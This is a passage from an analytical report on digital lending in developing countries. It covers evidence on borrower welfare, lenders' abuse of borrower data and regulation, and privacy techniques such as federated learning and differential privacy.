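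The 6.3-point figure is uncertain, with a margin of error that runs from about half a point to 12 points. In the plain survey averages, about 63% of all households on each side of the cut-off had cut their spending after a shock, so the gap appears only after the researchers allow for the trend in scores. That adjustment is standard, but a finding visible without it would be more convincing. The study may also understate the benefit, because it compares earlier access with later access. Customers below the line could qualify later by saving in their accounts, and 21% of them had an M-Shwari loan by the time of the survey.

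The Nigerian trial found no improvement in how people coped with shocks, and no significant change in income, spending or women's economic power. But among applicants whom the app would normally have refused, automatic approval raised an index of life satisfaction and freedom from depression by 0.28 standard deviations, a large gain that came mostly from fewer symptoms of depression. (A standard deviation is roughly how far a typical person is from the average.)

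An effect of that size needs explaining. Björkegren and colleagues cite a review in which cash gifts averaging $956, adjusted for local prices, improved mental health by about 0.1 standard deviations. Their approved applicants borrowed only $86 more, also adjusted for local prices, and had to pay it back. Björkegren and colleagues suggest that the timing matters, because people got the money when they asked for it. But only about 3% of the people in the trial completed the survey, and borrowers had yet to repay 46% of the credit, so many had received the money but not yet felt the cost of repaying it. Offering larger first loans made no difference to mood. Björkegren and colleagues published the trial in 2025 with the same main results, under the more neutral title *Welfare Effects of Digital Credit*.

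Brailovskaya and colleagues found that access to loans in Malawi raised the share of people satisfied with their finances by 12 percentage points, from 55%. They found no significant effect on debt, savings or a broader index of financial security. Almost nobody used the loans to deal with a shock. Among people whose shock required money, the median amount needed was $26, many times what a first loan provided.

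Loans meant for investment might do more. *Access to Digital Credit for Smallholder Farmers* (2026) reports on a trial in southern Ghana in which credit increased farm spending but had few significant effects on later outcomes. According to VoxDev's *Can digital credit unlock investment in smallholder farms?* (2026), the cocoa farmers' profits did not rise, mainly because supplies arrived too late in the planting season. The trial is therefore a weak test of what well-timed credit could do.

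### One study with much larger gains

Chen and colleagues report much bigger improvements from the random approvals in Kenya. They do not name the lender, but Nairobi Business Monthly identifies it as Tala, a large loan-app company. The approved applicants took an average of 4.5 loans over 158 days. Compared with similar applicants who had not yet received a loan, they reported incomes 20.8% higher and were 23.5% more likely to be in work. The sums mentioned in their text messages were 14.9% larger, and they visited 9.4% more cities. The gains in income and employment were greater for people with no credit bureau score, the group that alternative data is supposed to help.

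Approvals were random, but the comparison behind these figures was not. The researchers could measure a change only for people who applied again, and Tala does not accept a new application from someone who still owes it money. Suppose 100 people get loans and 100 do not, 20 in each group are about to lose their jobs, and the loans have no effect. If the 20 borrowers who lose their jobs default, they drop out of the study, while the 20 people without loans who lose theirs can apply again and stay in. The remaining borrowers then look better off on average than the people without loans.

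Chen and colleagues tried to account for differences in who reapplied by matching borrowers to refused applicants with similar scores and application dates. They also ran a second test on data that the app collects every month, whether or not anyone applies again. In this test, the average sum mentioned in borrowers' texts was 24.1% larger and their mobile-money balances were 4.4% higher. These results make it less likely that the gains only reflect who reapplied, but the test excludes anyone who deleted the app and does not cover income or employment.

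Phone activity is also a doubtful measure of well-being. In Togo, Aiken and colleagues trained their model to predict poverty as measured by a survey, but here the researchers treated phone activity as the outcome. Someone who passes more phone masts may have found work or be travelling to find money for a repayment. Extra texts may come from friends or other lenders. One of the measures was the share of a borrower's contacts who had repaid Tala on time, which reflects the contacts' behaviour more than the borrower's.

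Borrowers may also have tried to look prosperous, as some Nairobi bank customers did to raise their credit limits. The income and employment figures come from loan application forms, on which all applicants have a reason to exaggerate and repeat borrowers have had more practice. Chen and colleagues published the study in *The Accounting Review* in 2025. Tala, which supplied the data, has promoted the findings and wrote that they had made it "more confident than ever" in its position (Tala, 2025). The results suggest that the loans helped some people, but the percentages make the size of the gains look much more certain than it is.

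### Borrowing without knowing the price

Most borrowers say they are happy with these loans. In Nigeria, 94% did not regret taking one, and in Malawi 90% liked Kutchova. But only 29% of the Malawian borrowers knew the exact fee, and fewer than half knew there was a late fee. Airtel's published terms listed the late fee as 2.5%, but it was actually 12.5%. First-time borrowers learned the true figure from a text message 22 hours before the deadline. Airtel charged the late fee and then collected the debt automatically. About a fifth of the loans that missed the deadline were repaid within a day, which Brailovskaya and colleagues take to mean that the borrowers already had the money in their accounts.

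Ignorance of the loan terms doesn't seem to be the main problem, because explaining them didn't reduce defaults. In a study of 26,467 newly eligible customers, Brailovskaya and colleagues gave a random group a 15-minute automated phone lesson and three text messages. The lesson covered the fee, the due date, the existence of late fees and how the cost of borrowing adds up. It improved people's knowledge, but over the next nine months the share who borrowed rose by 1.9 points, from 40.6%, and the share who ever defaulted rose by 1.6 points, from 19.7%.

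People may have expected the loans to cost even more than they did. Their other options were often expensive too, with moneylenders charging about 36% over two months. The lesson also understated the late fee, because the researchers relied on Airtel's published terms and learned the real fee only when they received the loan records. The trial gives reason to doubt that better information alone will prevent defaults, and some support to Aggarwal's preference for regulating the loans themselves. It does not show that borrowers were wrong to want the money.

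### When a loan goes wrong

*The Impact of Digital Credit in Developing Economies* (Park, Blumenstock and Robinson, 2022) reviewed eight studies. The three with rigorous results on borrowers' welfare, the M-Shwari, Kutchova and Nigerian studies, found modest benefits and no statistically significant harm. On this evidence, access to a small loan from an established lender probably leaves the average new borrower slightly better off, mainly by making a bad month easier, but does not lift people out of poverty.

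The finding may not apply to other lenders. Park and colleagues warn that fraudulent loan apps are common, and companies that cheat their customers are unlikely to invite researchers in. According to Chen and colleagues, Tala neither sells borrowers' data nor tells their families when they default. The borrowers had thin records but were better off than most people in their countries. In the studies Park and colleagues compare, borrowers averaged 10.8 to 14.2 years of education, against national averages of 4.7 to 6.7 years.

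Some borrowers can also lose even when the average effect is positive. If 80 borrowers gain $5 each and 20 lose $15 each, the average gain is $1. *Predicting the Distribution of Treatment Effects* (2024) estimates the minimum share of losers in five trials of traditional microcredit, which usually involves larger loans and slower approval than digital lending. In Bosnia, it estimates that between 10.8% and 94.6% of households would have had higher incomes without the loan. The digital loan studies include no such estimate, although 23% of the Nigerian borrowers defaulted at least once.

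Borrowers who default often lose the chance to borrow again, and their credit files can be damaged. M-Shwari's lender reports people to a credit bureau after 120 days without payment. A person who had no file can therefore acquire a bad one over a debt of about $5, the outcome NCLC warned of when it argued that a bad history is worse than none. According to reports cited by Park and colleagues, lenders in countries such as Kenya have listed millions of people with credit bureaus. Mwesigwa and colleagues found that the default rate on digital loans in Kenya has reached 40% at times. In April 2020 Kenya's central bank suspended the reporting of missed payments on loans below 5 million shillings (about $50,000) as part of its Covid relief.

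Borrowers who repay may not build a useful credit record either. Tala also stopped reporting good repayment to the credit bureaus, because a bank may hold an outstanding digital loan against an applicant. Someone who repays ten loans on time can get larger or cheaper loans from Tala, but a bank checking the bureaus' records won't see those repayments. People who got credit through alternative data may then stay dependent on the lender that first scored them.

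Some borrowers who default can repay and borrow again. In *Helping Borrowers Recover from Loan Default*, Burlando, Kuhn and colleagues ran a randomised trial with customers of an African digital lender who were 90 to 150 days overdue. Offering to split the debt into four weekly instalments raised the share who paid anything from 16% to 25%. About 80% of those who cleared their debts then borrowed from the same lender again. The plans did not otherwise improve borrowers' welfare. Messages saying that repayment would restore access to credit did not raise repayment on average, and may have increased people's stress and made them feel less financially secure.

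### Both groups were on record

None of these studies measures how being recorded by a lender affects people, because those who could not borrow had handed over their data too. In Malawi, the scoring firm rated 590,000 Airtel customers who had not used Kutchova before and found about 44,000 eligible for a loan; the rest could not borrow. In Nigeria, the people who could borrow and the people who could not had all installed the app. In Kenya, Tala's app kept collecting data from refused applicants for months, which let Chen and colleagues compare them with borrowers.

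Existing studies compare only approved applicants with refused ones, which shows the effect of the loan. Both groups gave up data, so if a leak, a sale of data or a lender's harassment hurt them equally, the harm would not appear in the difference between them. To measure the effect of having one's data collected, researchers would also need to compare refused applicants with a third group that neither borrowed nor gave up any data.

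## How the data is used against the people it describes

Penalty notices, complaints and interviews provide evidence that the records themselves harm people. They are better evidence of how the harm happens than of how often, because many people never complain. Some lenders use records to pressure borrowers, and firms can use them to find people who will accept a bad deal. Records can also leak, and an agency that collected them to help people may pass them to a government those people fear.

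### Shaming borrowers through their contacts

A loan app may ask to read the phone's contact list when the borrower installs it. If the borrower later misses a payment, the lender's collectors call or text people on the list, possibly including the borrower's parents and employer, to tell them about the debt. Global Voices' *Kenyan money lending apps invade borrowers' privacy to recover debts* (2024) describes threats to people who were one day late. This also harms the contacts, who never agreed to let the lender have their numbers.

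A lender whose customers own little can use their contact lists as collateral. Suppose it earns a margin *r* of 20% on good loans and loses a share *l* of 80% of each bad one. It breaks even on borrowers whose chance of default is *r* / (*r* + *l*), or 20%. If shaming defaulters in front of their contacts cuts the loss to 30%, the break-even chance of default rises to 40%. The lender can then accept people it would otherwise refuse, so some of them may lose access to these loans if shaming is banned.

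Some evidence from Nigeria supports this. Prime Business Africa's *Loan Apps* (2023) reports that the Federal Competition and Consumer Protection Commission (FCCPC), which regulates the country's loan apps, linked a rise in defaults to a fall in harassment. The commission worried that unpaid debts could cause lenders to collapse. The rise could have other causes, but the link is what we would expect from the arithmetic.

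### Fines and bans

Kenya's data protection commissioner has fined several lenders. Switch TV, a Kenyan broadcaster, reports a penalty of 2,975,000 shillings against Mulla Pride, which ran the apps KeCredit and Faircash. The company had obtained people's names and numbers from third parties and used them to make threats. Clyde & Co's *Data protection compliance in Kenya* (2023) lists three penalties from September 2023, ranging from 1.85 million to 4.55 million shillings, including one against a school.

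A fine may do little to change a lender's behavior. Another lender, Whitepath, faced a 5 million shilling fine in 2023 after nearly 150 complaints that it had read customers' contacts without permission and sent unwanted messages, according to Techpoint Africa. The fine was the legal maximum, about $34,000, an amount that TechCabal's *Kenya fines two digital lenders $20,000 for abusing user data* describes as too small to punish highly profitable lenders. In November 2024, Whitepath's collectors called Dennis Caleb Owuor and demanded that he pay as the guarantor of someone else's loan, though he had never agreed to be one. The company ignored the commissioner's investigation. Its second fine was 250,000 shillings, a twentieth of the first, according to TechCabal's *Kenyan digital lender Whitepath fined $2,000 for unlawful data use* (2025).

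In December 2023, Babatunde Irukera, head of Nigeria's regulator, the FCCPC, said it had cut harassing and defamatory messages from loan apps by 80% (Nairametrics, *FCCPC reports 80% drop in loan app harassment*, 2023). Less than two months later, its acting head, Adamu Abdullahi, warned of an upsurge in violations (Akintaro, *FCCPC raises alarm as loan apps continue to violate its regulation*, 2024). Abdullahi thought that rising defaults might have driven lenders back to harassment. If so, enforcement had suppressed harassment for a while without removing the reason for it.

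The commission then obtained stronger powers. FCCPC's *Digital Lending* (2025) announces fines of up to 100 million naira or 1% of turnover, and bans of up to five years for directors. The rules forbid lenders from harassing borrowers or their contacts, or reading contact lists without authorisation, according to Chambers' *Fintech 2026* (2026).

Court challenges soon interrupted enforcement. *FCCPC expands approved airtime lenders to nine amid ongoing court battle* (The Sun Nigeria, 2026) reports that the commission suspended the framework on 22 May 2026 and that a court injunction still stood against it in June. In July a court upheld the commission's powers and enforcement resumed (Suleiman, 2026, *FCCPC resumes digital lending regulations as court upholds powers*). Two days later, news emerged that WASPAN, an industry group, had appealed and asked for an order to stop enforcement (Agbo,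 2026, *WASPAN challenges FCCPC's digital lending powers at Court of Appeal*).

By September many Nigerians were finding instant loans harder to get. Usim (2026), in *Instant loans shrink as new FCCPC rules tighten lending*, attributes this to lenders tightening their conditions to comply with the new rules. The rules cover far more than contact lists, so it is unclear how much of the decline came from banning lenders from shaming borrowers. Still, the case shows that protecting borrowers can reduce their access to loans, which critics of data collection sometimes overlook.

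### Whether regulated lenders already behave

The best figures, from India, only partly support lenders' frequent claim that criminals do the shaming and that licensed firms already forbid it. The Reserve Bank of India's *Report of the Working Group on Digital Lending* (2021) counted about 1,100 loan apps available to Indian Android users early that year and classed about 600 as illegal. The bank's public portal received some 2,562 complaints about lending apps between January 2020 and March 2021. Most concerned firms that the bank did not regulate, but a "significant chunk" concerned apps working with regulated non-bank lenders, especially small ones.

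Later figures weaken the reply further. According to Inc42's *Digital Lending Apps*, between April 2021 and November 2022 the Reserve Bank received 12,903 complaints against banks and other regulated lenders over loan apps and harassment by debt collectors. Some of these must concern ordinary collectors who never used an app, so the two totals are not directly comparable, but the complaints still show that a licence does not guarantee decent treatment.

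Monthly complaints to the portal fell from 919 in December 2020 to 250 in March 2021. Part of the fall may reflect fading publicity, because the December peak came after a Reserve Bank press release had warned the public about such apps and told people where to complain. The counts include complaints about high charges and mis-selling as well as harassment, and they are not adjusted for the number of loans.

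India has since written the ban into its rules. Under directions from 2025, the Reserve Bank of India requires regulated lenders to keep their own and their partners' apps from accessing contact lists, call logs and stored files. An app may use the camera, microphone or location once, to sign up a customer who agrees. The bank also publishes a directory of approved lenders' apps so that borrowers can check whether an app is linked to an approved lender, but the lenders supply and certify the entries, and the bank does not verify them. In December 2025, members of parliament asked how many unauthorised apps the government had found or shut down. The finance minister's reply, reprinted in TaxGuru's *Government Cracks Down on Unauthorized Digital Loan Apps* (2025), gave no number.

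App stores can restrict lenders that have no licence. On 31 May 2023 Google began barring personal-loan apps in its Play Store from reading contacts, photos, call logs and precise location, according to Android Authority's *Personal loan apps will get less predatory* (2023), and it still bars them from contacts and photos. In India it had already removed over 2,500 of the 3,500 to 4,000 loan apps it reviewed between April 2021 and July 2022, according to a government reply to the Parliament of India. NDTV's *Centre Blocks Over 3,700 Apps To Curb Cyber Fraud* (2026) reports that the Indian government had itself blocked 3,718 apps by the end of June, though that total includes other fraudulent apps as well as loan apps.

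Google's rule probably does more than any single fine, but it has gaps. The Indian working group found loan apps in about 81 app stores, and Google polices only its own. Whitepath called Owuor eighteen months after the ban took effect. Lenders can also get phone numbers without access to a borrower's contact list, by asking for a few references or buying the numbers.

A distant lender needs a borrower's contact list to carry out mass shaming because, unlike a village moneylender, it does not already know the borrower's family. Lenders do not need the list to judge risk, since Björkegren and Grissen's phone models worked without it. Banning the collection of contact lists would therefore reduce a lender's accuracy only slightly, and would mainly take away a way to collect debts.

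### Finding the customers who will overpay

A firm can also use a fuller record to decide whom to approach and on what terms. Kutchova's most profitable customers in Malawi were those who repaid late, and bank or phone records could help a lender seek out such people. The records may show when a customer gets paid, whether they run out of money before payday, and whether they bet.

*Data Privacy and Algorithmic Inequality* (Liu, Sockin and Xiong, 2023) models a market in which some consumers struggle with self-control. Shared data helps sellers match people with ordinary goods they want, which benefits most consumers, but it also helps sellers of tempting goods find those who cannot resist. A right to withhold data does not fully protect them, because other people's choices about sharing affect how much sellers can infer about those who refuse. In Rajan and Xiong's model, by contrast, such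 a right could help every borrower. Their lender wants to know who will repay, while the sellers here also look for people with poor self-control.

There is evidence that firms already aim worse terms at people who are less likely to notice them. In *Do Credit Card Companies Screen for Behavioral Biases?* (2016), Ru and Schoar found that US credit-card issuers sent less educated people offers with lower introductory rates but higher charges for paying late or exceeding the limit. Issuers also had a reason to limit such offers, because customers who overlook these charges may be more likely to default. When states made unemployment benefits more generous, which reduced the risk of default, issuers relied more on hidden and delayed charges.

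That last result is a reason to worry about better credit data. If the risk of default restrains lenders from exploiting inattentive customers, a model that identifies which of those customers will still repay removes some of that restraint. Ru and Schoar did not test this, and the same model could equally let a lender offer those customers a cheaper loan. The outcome would depend on competition and price rules.

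Marketers can get some of this information without seeing anyone's credit file. Robinson + Yu described US credit bureaus selling scores averaged over small groups of neighbouring households, which give a marketer a fair idea of a family's finances without revealing its individual score. In January 2025, staff at the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, published early findings on surveillance pricing, where sellers use personal data to set the price each customer sees. They found that firms supplying pricing tools could use a shopper's location, browsing history and even mouse movements. The staff used hypothetical examples to protect confidential business information, so the findings do not establish how often anyone pays more.

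Individual cases are often more mundane. In Kenya, an agent of the lender Platinum Credit made a sales call to Samuel Kamau and already had details of his vehicle and identity card. The agent said the company's management had passed them on. Money254's *Govt Orders Digital Lender to Pay Ksh400K Over a Single Phone Call* reports that the commissioner ordered the company to pay Kamau 400,000 shillings, more than Whitepath's second fine.

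The reply that regulated lenders bar such uses is weakest here, because large US card issuers are regulated banks, and a low introductory rate followed by high late fees is an ordinary, lawful product. The issuers also did not need phone records to target people by education. Firms can exploit customers with quite crude information, and extra data would make the targeting more precise, though how much more is unsettled. Aggarwal's preference for regulating the loans has the advantage of working either way, since a cap on late fees protects an inattentive borrower however the lender found them.

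### Aid records in the hands of a feared government

Function creep means using data for purposes other than the one it was collected for. The most serious documented case in aid concerns the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim people whom Myanmar denies citizenship. More than 700,000 fled to Bangladesh in 2017 during a military crackdown. In 2018 the UN refugee agency, UNHCR, and the Bangladeshi government jointly registered the refugees, recording their families, places of origin, fingerprints, iris scans and photographs. They issued the "Smart Card" that refugees needed to get food, health care and other services.

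Bangladesh also used the information to ask Myanmar who was eligible to return. Human Rights Watch's *UN Shared Rohingya Data Without Informed Consent* (2021) reports that Bangladesh submitted at least 830,000 names between 2018 and 2021, with thumbprint images and other details. From 2019, the data came from the joint registration. Myanmar agreed to take back about 42,000 people.

Human Rights Watch interviewed 24 refugees, and all but one said they had understood the registration as a way to get the card and be counted. One of them noticed on the way home that "yes" was ticked beside sharing data with Myanmar on an English-language receipt, though nobody had asked. Only three of the 24 could read English. The one person who remembered the question felt unable to refuse, for fear of losing the card. Twenty-one learned later that Myanmar had cleared them for return, and went into hiding in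 other camps. Bangladesh had not forced anyone back this time, but it had done so in the 1970s and 1990s.

UNHCR disputes this account. Its *Statement on refugee registration and data collection in Bangladesh* (2021) says that staff asked separately about sharing data with Myanmar, confirmed each family's consent at least twice, and gave the same help to those who refused. UNHCR also told Human Rights Watch that its monitoring had found no harm from the sharing, and conceded that fuller explanations might have helped some refugees.

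Twenty-four interviews are too few to establish what happened at hundreds of thousands of registrations. The sample also leans heavily towards people whom Myanmar had cleared, who made up only about 5% of those on the lists. But UNHCR said that the vast majority had consented and did not say how many refused, which would have been the simplest evidence that people felt free to refuse. Its staff had also sent mixed messages about the exercise. In November 2018 an official told Reuters that it was "not linked to repatriation". UNHCR later said Reuters had quoted the official selectively.

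UNHCR had rules against much of this. Under its guidelines, it should not share individual case information with the authorities of a refugee's home country. Under its handbook, it should avoid linking registration for aid with registration for return, because people may think they must agree to one to get the other. UNHCR replied that the handbook rule does not cover eligibility checks. It was also supposed to assess the risks to people's data before entering such an arrangement, but it carried out several smaller assessments instead of a full one.

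UNHCR's best argument is that the records could help the refugees. Most Rohingya have no papers proving that they come from Myanmar, and without proof they may never be able to claim a right to return. Later events give this argument some support. ABC News' *Myanmar says over 300,000 Rohingya refugees verified for repatriation* (2026) reports that by the end of July Myanmar had checked 426,545 of the 828,824 people on Bangladesh's list and accepted 308,797 as former residents of Rakhine, the state they fled. Myanmar calls the Rohingya "Bengalis" to imply that they settled there illegally, so accepting them as former residents could matter, although it does not make anyone a citizen.

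In the same check, Myanmar labelled 4,241 people as having taken part in terrorism. Earlier, in 2021, a refugee told Human Rights Watch that he had found his name on a Myanmar list of suspected insurgents and feared that his clearance for return was a trap. A refugee on such a list has little chance of challenging it and a strong reason never to go back. No large-scale return has taken place, so the worst outcome remains a risk.

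The fuller record mattered in this case because Bangladesh's own 2017 registration of the refugees lacked details of families and home villages that Myanmar's checks would need, as UNHCR's own evaluators noted. An aid card does not obviously require those details. Bangladesh and UNHCR acted under a signed agreement, so the harm did not depend on a thief or a rogue official. Human Rights Watch recommends collecting data for aid and data for return in separate exercises, with a strict barrier between the databases. Refugees who want to prove a right to return could still do so, without everyone who needs food having to take part.

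### Leaks

Sometimes a lender gives records to the wrong people. Kenyans.co.ke's *Lenders Risk Paying Compensation for Sharing Clients' Financial Data Without Consent* describes a complaint that a Kenyan microfinance institution sent a borrower's payslips, promotion letter, identity card and six months of bank statements to the borrower's colleagues and guarantor. The lender never answered the complaint, so the commissioner decided the case on the borrower's account. Cash-flow lenders ask for these kinds of documents, and the colleagues learned far more from them than they would have from hearing that the borrower had a loan.

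Attackers can expose many more people at once. In January 2022 the International Committee of the Red Cross disclosed that intruders had accessed personal data on more than 515,000 people, collected by at least 60 national Red Cross and Red Crescent societies. Those affected included missing people and their relatives, detainees, and families separated by war, disaster or migration. The intruders had entered through an unpatched flaw and stayed for 70 days. The next month, the committee said it had no evidence that anyone had published or traded the data. Lending data has leaked on a larger scale. In 2017 attackers stole information on about 147 million people from Equifax, one of the three national US credit bureaus.

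A breach requires a careless or hostile person and data worth taking, but storing such data is sometimes unavoidable. The Red Cross cannot reunite families without their names. A lender has less reason to keep an applicant's records after refusing the loan, and refused applicants can outnumber accepted ones. Kutchova's scoring firm judged that most of the people it scored were ineligible, so a leak of its records would mainly expose people who could not borrow.

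Rules on storage address this misuse more directly than promises of good conduct. India's 2025 directions let a regulated lender's partners keep only basic details, such as a customer's name, address and contact information. Neither the lender nor its partners may store biometric data unless the law allows it. Borrowers can also ask to have their data deleted. Illegal apps will ignore these rules, but lawful companies that follow them will hold fewer bank statements and other records that could leak.

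## Whether less data, or no scoring, would do as well

Rules such as India's limit what a lender may keep, but a lender can also ask for less. This is central to data minimisation, the principle of collecting and keeping only what a stated purpose needs. If one kind of record predicts repayment nearly as well as ten, customers gain little from handing over the other nine. Some lenders may not need a score at all, because they can lend small sums to almost everybody and learn from who repays.

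### Dropping inputs

The simplest test is to remove some of a model's inputs and see how much accuracy it loses. *Effective credit scoring using limited mobile phone data* (Shema, 2019) describes such a test in Rwanda. Mwesigwa and colleagues cite it for the finding that airtime top-ups (prepaid phone credit) alone predicted repayment about as well as much fuller phone data.

A little statistics shows how that can happen. *The Data Minimization Principle in Machine Learning* (2024) gives a formula for the error that a simple model adds when it drops a set of inputs *S* that are unrelated to one another:

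extra error = sum over *S* of Cov(*y*, *x*ᵢ)² / *σ*ᵢ²

Here *y* is the outcome, *x*ᵢ is an input and *σ*ᵢ² is the input's variance. Dropping an input reduces the share of the outcome's variance that is explained by the input's squared correlation with the outcome. The strongest phone indicators in Björkegren and Grissen's study had a correlation with repayment of about 0.16, so dropping one would reduce that share by about 2.6 percentage points. But a hundred weak inputs, uncorrelated with each other and each with a correlation of only 0.05 with the outcome, would together explain 25% of the variance.

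Different measures taken from phone data are usually correlated with each other, however. Suppose top-ups and the number of calls each have a correlation of *a* = 0.15 with repayment, and a correlation of *r* = 0.8 with each other, because people who call more have to buy more airtime. Together they explain 2*a*² / (1 + *r*), or 2.5%, of the variance in repayment, while top-ups alone explain 2.25%. A lender that didn't collect the call log would lose only 0.25 percentage points of explained variance, and it wouldn't learn whom its customers call.

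Shema's result may not carry over to cash loans. Shema worked with an airtime lender, whose customers repay out of their next top-up, so their top-up history is close to a record of their chances to repay. Someone who borrows cash can top up every day and still not repay the loan.

Other studies suggest that wide access to a phone does not guarantee accuracy. Ots, Liiv and Tur (2020), in *Mobile Phone Usage Data for Credit Scoring*, listed what a loan app could request from an Android phone, including calendar entries, contacts, installed apps, and the dates and locations of photos. They left out the most sensitive items, such as the content of texts, and reduced the rest to 22 inputs for 2,503 customers of a European lender. Their best AUC was 0.62. That may overstate the method's accuracy, because the test included only about 250 people and the same method scored 0.52 on a larger test group.

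A lender can also make more profit with less data. *The Value of Big Data for Credit Scoring* (2020) reports that combining call records with traditional data gave the highest AUC, but that a model using only calling behaviour was the most profitable. That lender could drop every other source, though it would be keeping one of the most intrusive.

### Fewer inputs or fewer sources

Using fewer inputs may not reduce exposure. Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024), in *Fighting Sampling Bias*, used data from an online lender whose file on each applicant grew from seven basic facts to 2,409 inputs, drawn from credit bureaus, bank accounts, devices and online behaviour. In one analysis, they dropped near-duplicate inputs, leaving 1,549. This would not have reduced applicants' exposure, because the lender would still have read the same bank accounts to compute the remaining inputs. The Kenyan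 apps that read every text message to run a model with few inputs have the same problem.

Lenders protect people by dropping a whole source, so that the app never asks for permission to read it. They would therefore learn more from testing whole sources than from testing individual inputs. They could fit the model with and without the text messages, then with and without the bank account, and ask for a source only if leaving it out reduces accuracy enough to matter.

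Better methods can also replace additional data. Lenders misjudge their models because they see repayment only from people they accepted. Kozodoi and colleagues estimate that correcting for this when choosing how many people to approve would raise profit by about 8%, without collecting any new data about applicants. They also found that training on guesses about how rejected applicants would have repaid helped only modestly.

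Using less data is not always more acceptable to the people it describes. The Center for Financial Inclusion, a research group, commissioned phone interviews with 30 Rwandan mobile-money users in early 2021. Most thought it fair for a lender to look at mobile-money transactions, but only 12 approved of a lender looking at airtime top-ups, the data in Shema's slim model. One man compared checking top-ups to "trying to know how you eat daily". Another interviewee pointed out that some casual workers only receive calls and rarely buy airtime, so a model built on top-ups could give them lower scores for saving money.

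The interviewees were 30 city dwellers who had applied for digital loans before, so their views can't be generalised to Rwanda as a whole. Still, their preference poses a difficulty for data minimisation, because a mobile-money statement reveals far more than a list of top-ups. They seem to have cared less about how much the data revealed than about whether it was obviously connected to repaying a loan.

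Some large companies are choosing to use more data. Mawson (2025), in *Telco-powered credit score aims to add millions to formal economy*, reports that the credit bureau TransUnion and the phone company MTN launched a score based on call records for South Africans with little or no credit history.

### Where a person is exposed

Methods that let a lender use data without seeing all of it are often mentioned together, but they protect different people at different moments. In *SoK*, a survey of data minimisation in machine learning, Staab, Jovanović and colleagues (2025) distinguish six points at which someone could access the data. For borrowers, these reduce to three: when the lender collects the data, when it trains a model on past borrowers' records, and when it uses an applicant's record to decide about her.

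| Method | Collection | Training | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropping a whole source | Lender never receives it | Source plays no part | Source plays no part |
| Federated learning | Past borrowers' raw data stays where it is | What they send can still leak it | No protection |
| Differential privacy in training | No protection | Model reveals almost nothing about any one past borrower | No protection |
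| Scoring on the phone | Applicant's raw data stays on her phone | No protection | Lender sees only the score |
| Proof of a single fact | Lender receives a yes or a no | No protection | Lender sees only that fact |

Federated learning trains a shared model while the raw data stays on each person's or institution's own machine. The lender sends the current model to past borrowers' phones. Each phone calculates how the model should change to fit its owner's record and returns only that adjustment. The lender averages the adjustments and repeats the process.

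Staab and colleagues warn that a curious lender can extract a person's full record from a single adjustment. With logistic regression, which many lenders use, this takes one division. The adjustment to each weight is proportional to (*p* − *y*) · *x*, where *p* is the predicted risk, *y* is 1 for a default and 0 for repayment, and *x* is the input. The model's constant term has no input, so its adjustment is proportional to *p* − *y* by the same factor, and dividing a weight's adjustment by it gives *x*.

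Suppose a phone sends the lender an adjustment of 0.2 for the constant and 480 for monthly income. The lender can divide the second by the first to find that the customer earns $2,400 a month. To prevent this, engineers combine federated learning with encryption that lets the lender see only the sum of many people's adjustments, and often with differential privacy. The phones must also be able to do the training and take part in it, which is hard to achieve where customers own cheap handsets.

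Even a perfect method of training a model without seeing past borrowers' bank statements would not help a new applicant when she applies, because the lender still asks for hers. When several banks train a model together in this way, each one also keeps full records on its own customers.

### What differential privacy costs small groups

Differential privacy means adding measured random noise so that a result reveals almost nothing about any one person in the data. As Staab and colleagues state it, a randomised procedure *A* has (*ε*, *δ*)-differential privacy if, for any two datasets *X* and *X*′ that differ in one person's row, and for any set of possible results *O*,

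Pr[ *A*(*X*) ∈ *O* ] ≤ *e*^*ε* · Pr[ *A*(*X*′) ∈ *O* ] + *δ*

A smaller privacy parameter *ε* makes the guarantee stricter, and *δ* is a tiny allowance for failure that can be zero. If *ε* is 1 and *δ* is 0, no result can be more than *e*, or about 2.7, times as likely with a person's record in the data as without it. An employer who was 50% sure that the person was among a lender's past borrowers could be at most 73% sure after seeing the result.

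A lender may want to know how many people in a group defaulted. Adding or removing one person changes the count by at most one. The standard method adds noise to the count from a Laplace distribution, a bell-like curve with a sharper peak, with a scale of 1/*ε*. The noise has a standard deviation of √2/*ε*, about 1.4 when *ε* is 1. That is 1.4% of a group of 100 and 0.014% of a group of 10,000.

For one count the cost is small even in the smaller group. If 20% of people like these default, chance alone makes the rate in a group of 100 vary by about 4 percentage points, which is more than the noise adds. But fitting a model takes many such statistics, and each one uses up some of the promise. Under the simplest accounting, 50 counts that share an *ε* of 1 get 0.02 each:

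| Counts sharing an *ε* of 1 | Noise, group of 100 | Noise, group of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4% | 0.014% |
| 5 | 7.1% | 0.07% |
| 50 | 71% | 0.7% |

More refined accounting gives better figures than these, but the hundredfold gap between the groups remains. The people with thin records whom a lender most needs to understand are often a small group in its data, so a privacy rule that barely reduces accuracy for everyone else can make their scores useless. An older technique, in which statistical offices hide any table cell describing fewer than a set number of people, has a similar bias. Staab and colleagues note that it removes records for being rare, whether or not they are sensitive.

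The table also shows that dropping inputs and adding noise work well together. Each count in a model that needs five loses a tenth as much accuracy to noise as each count in a model that needs fifty. Staab and colleagues note that private training in general improves when irrelevant inputs are removed, but also that a lender needs more people's data to reach the same accuracy with differential privacy as without it. In the usual version, the lender collects that data unprotected and adds the noise later. This makes past borrowers safer from anyone who studies the finished model, but exposes more records to a thief who breaks into the lender's database.

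### Hiding the applicant from the lender

Differential privacy does not simply extend to the decision itself, because it requires that one person's record barely change the result, and a loan decision has to depend on the applicant's record. Staab and colleagues say an applicant could add noise to her own data before she sends it, but with a limit on how useful the result can be. With an *ε* of 1, her phone would answer a yes-or-no question truthfully 73% of the time, so a lender that asked whether she had overdrawn last month would get the wrong answer more than one time in four. The lender can correct for those errors across 10,000 customers, but not when it decides about her alone.

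Scoring on the phone works better here. The lender sends its model to the phone, and the app reads the messages or bank records, computes the score and returns only the result. A Kenyan app could calculate the M-Pesa totals it needs without sending any text about a clinic to a server. If the lender refused an applicant, it would hold almost nothing about her that could leak.

The lender, however, has to trust that nobody has tampered with the app, and skilled users can inspect the model to see what raises a score. The Nairobi experiment by Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight suggests that the second problem is manageable, because a rule designed to withstand gaming lost little accuracy when people could see it. The lender also needs training data, so some borrowers would still have to share the inputs behind their scores, though not the underlying messages.

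Checking for bias, however, is a reason to collect more data. IFC wants lenders to report results separately for men and women, which means recording each applicant's gender. A lender that collects as little data as possible may not be able to tell whether its model treats women worse.

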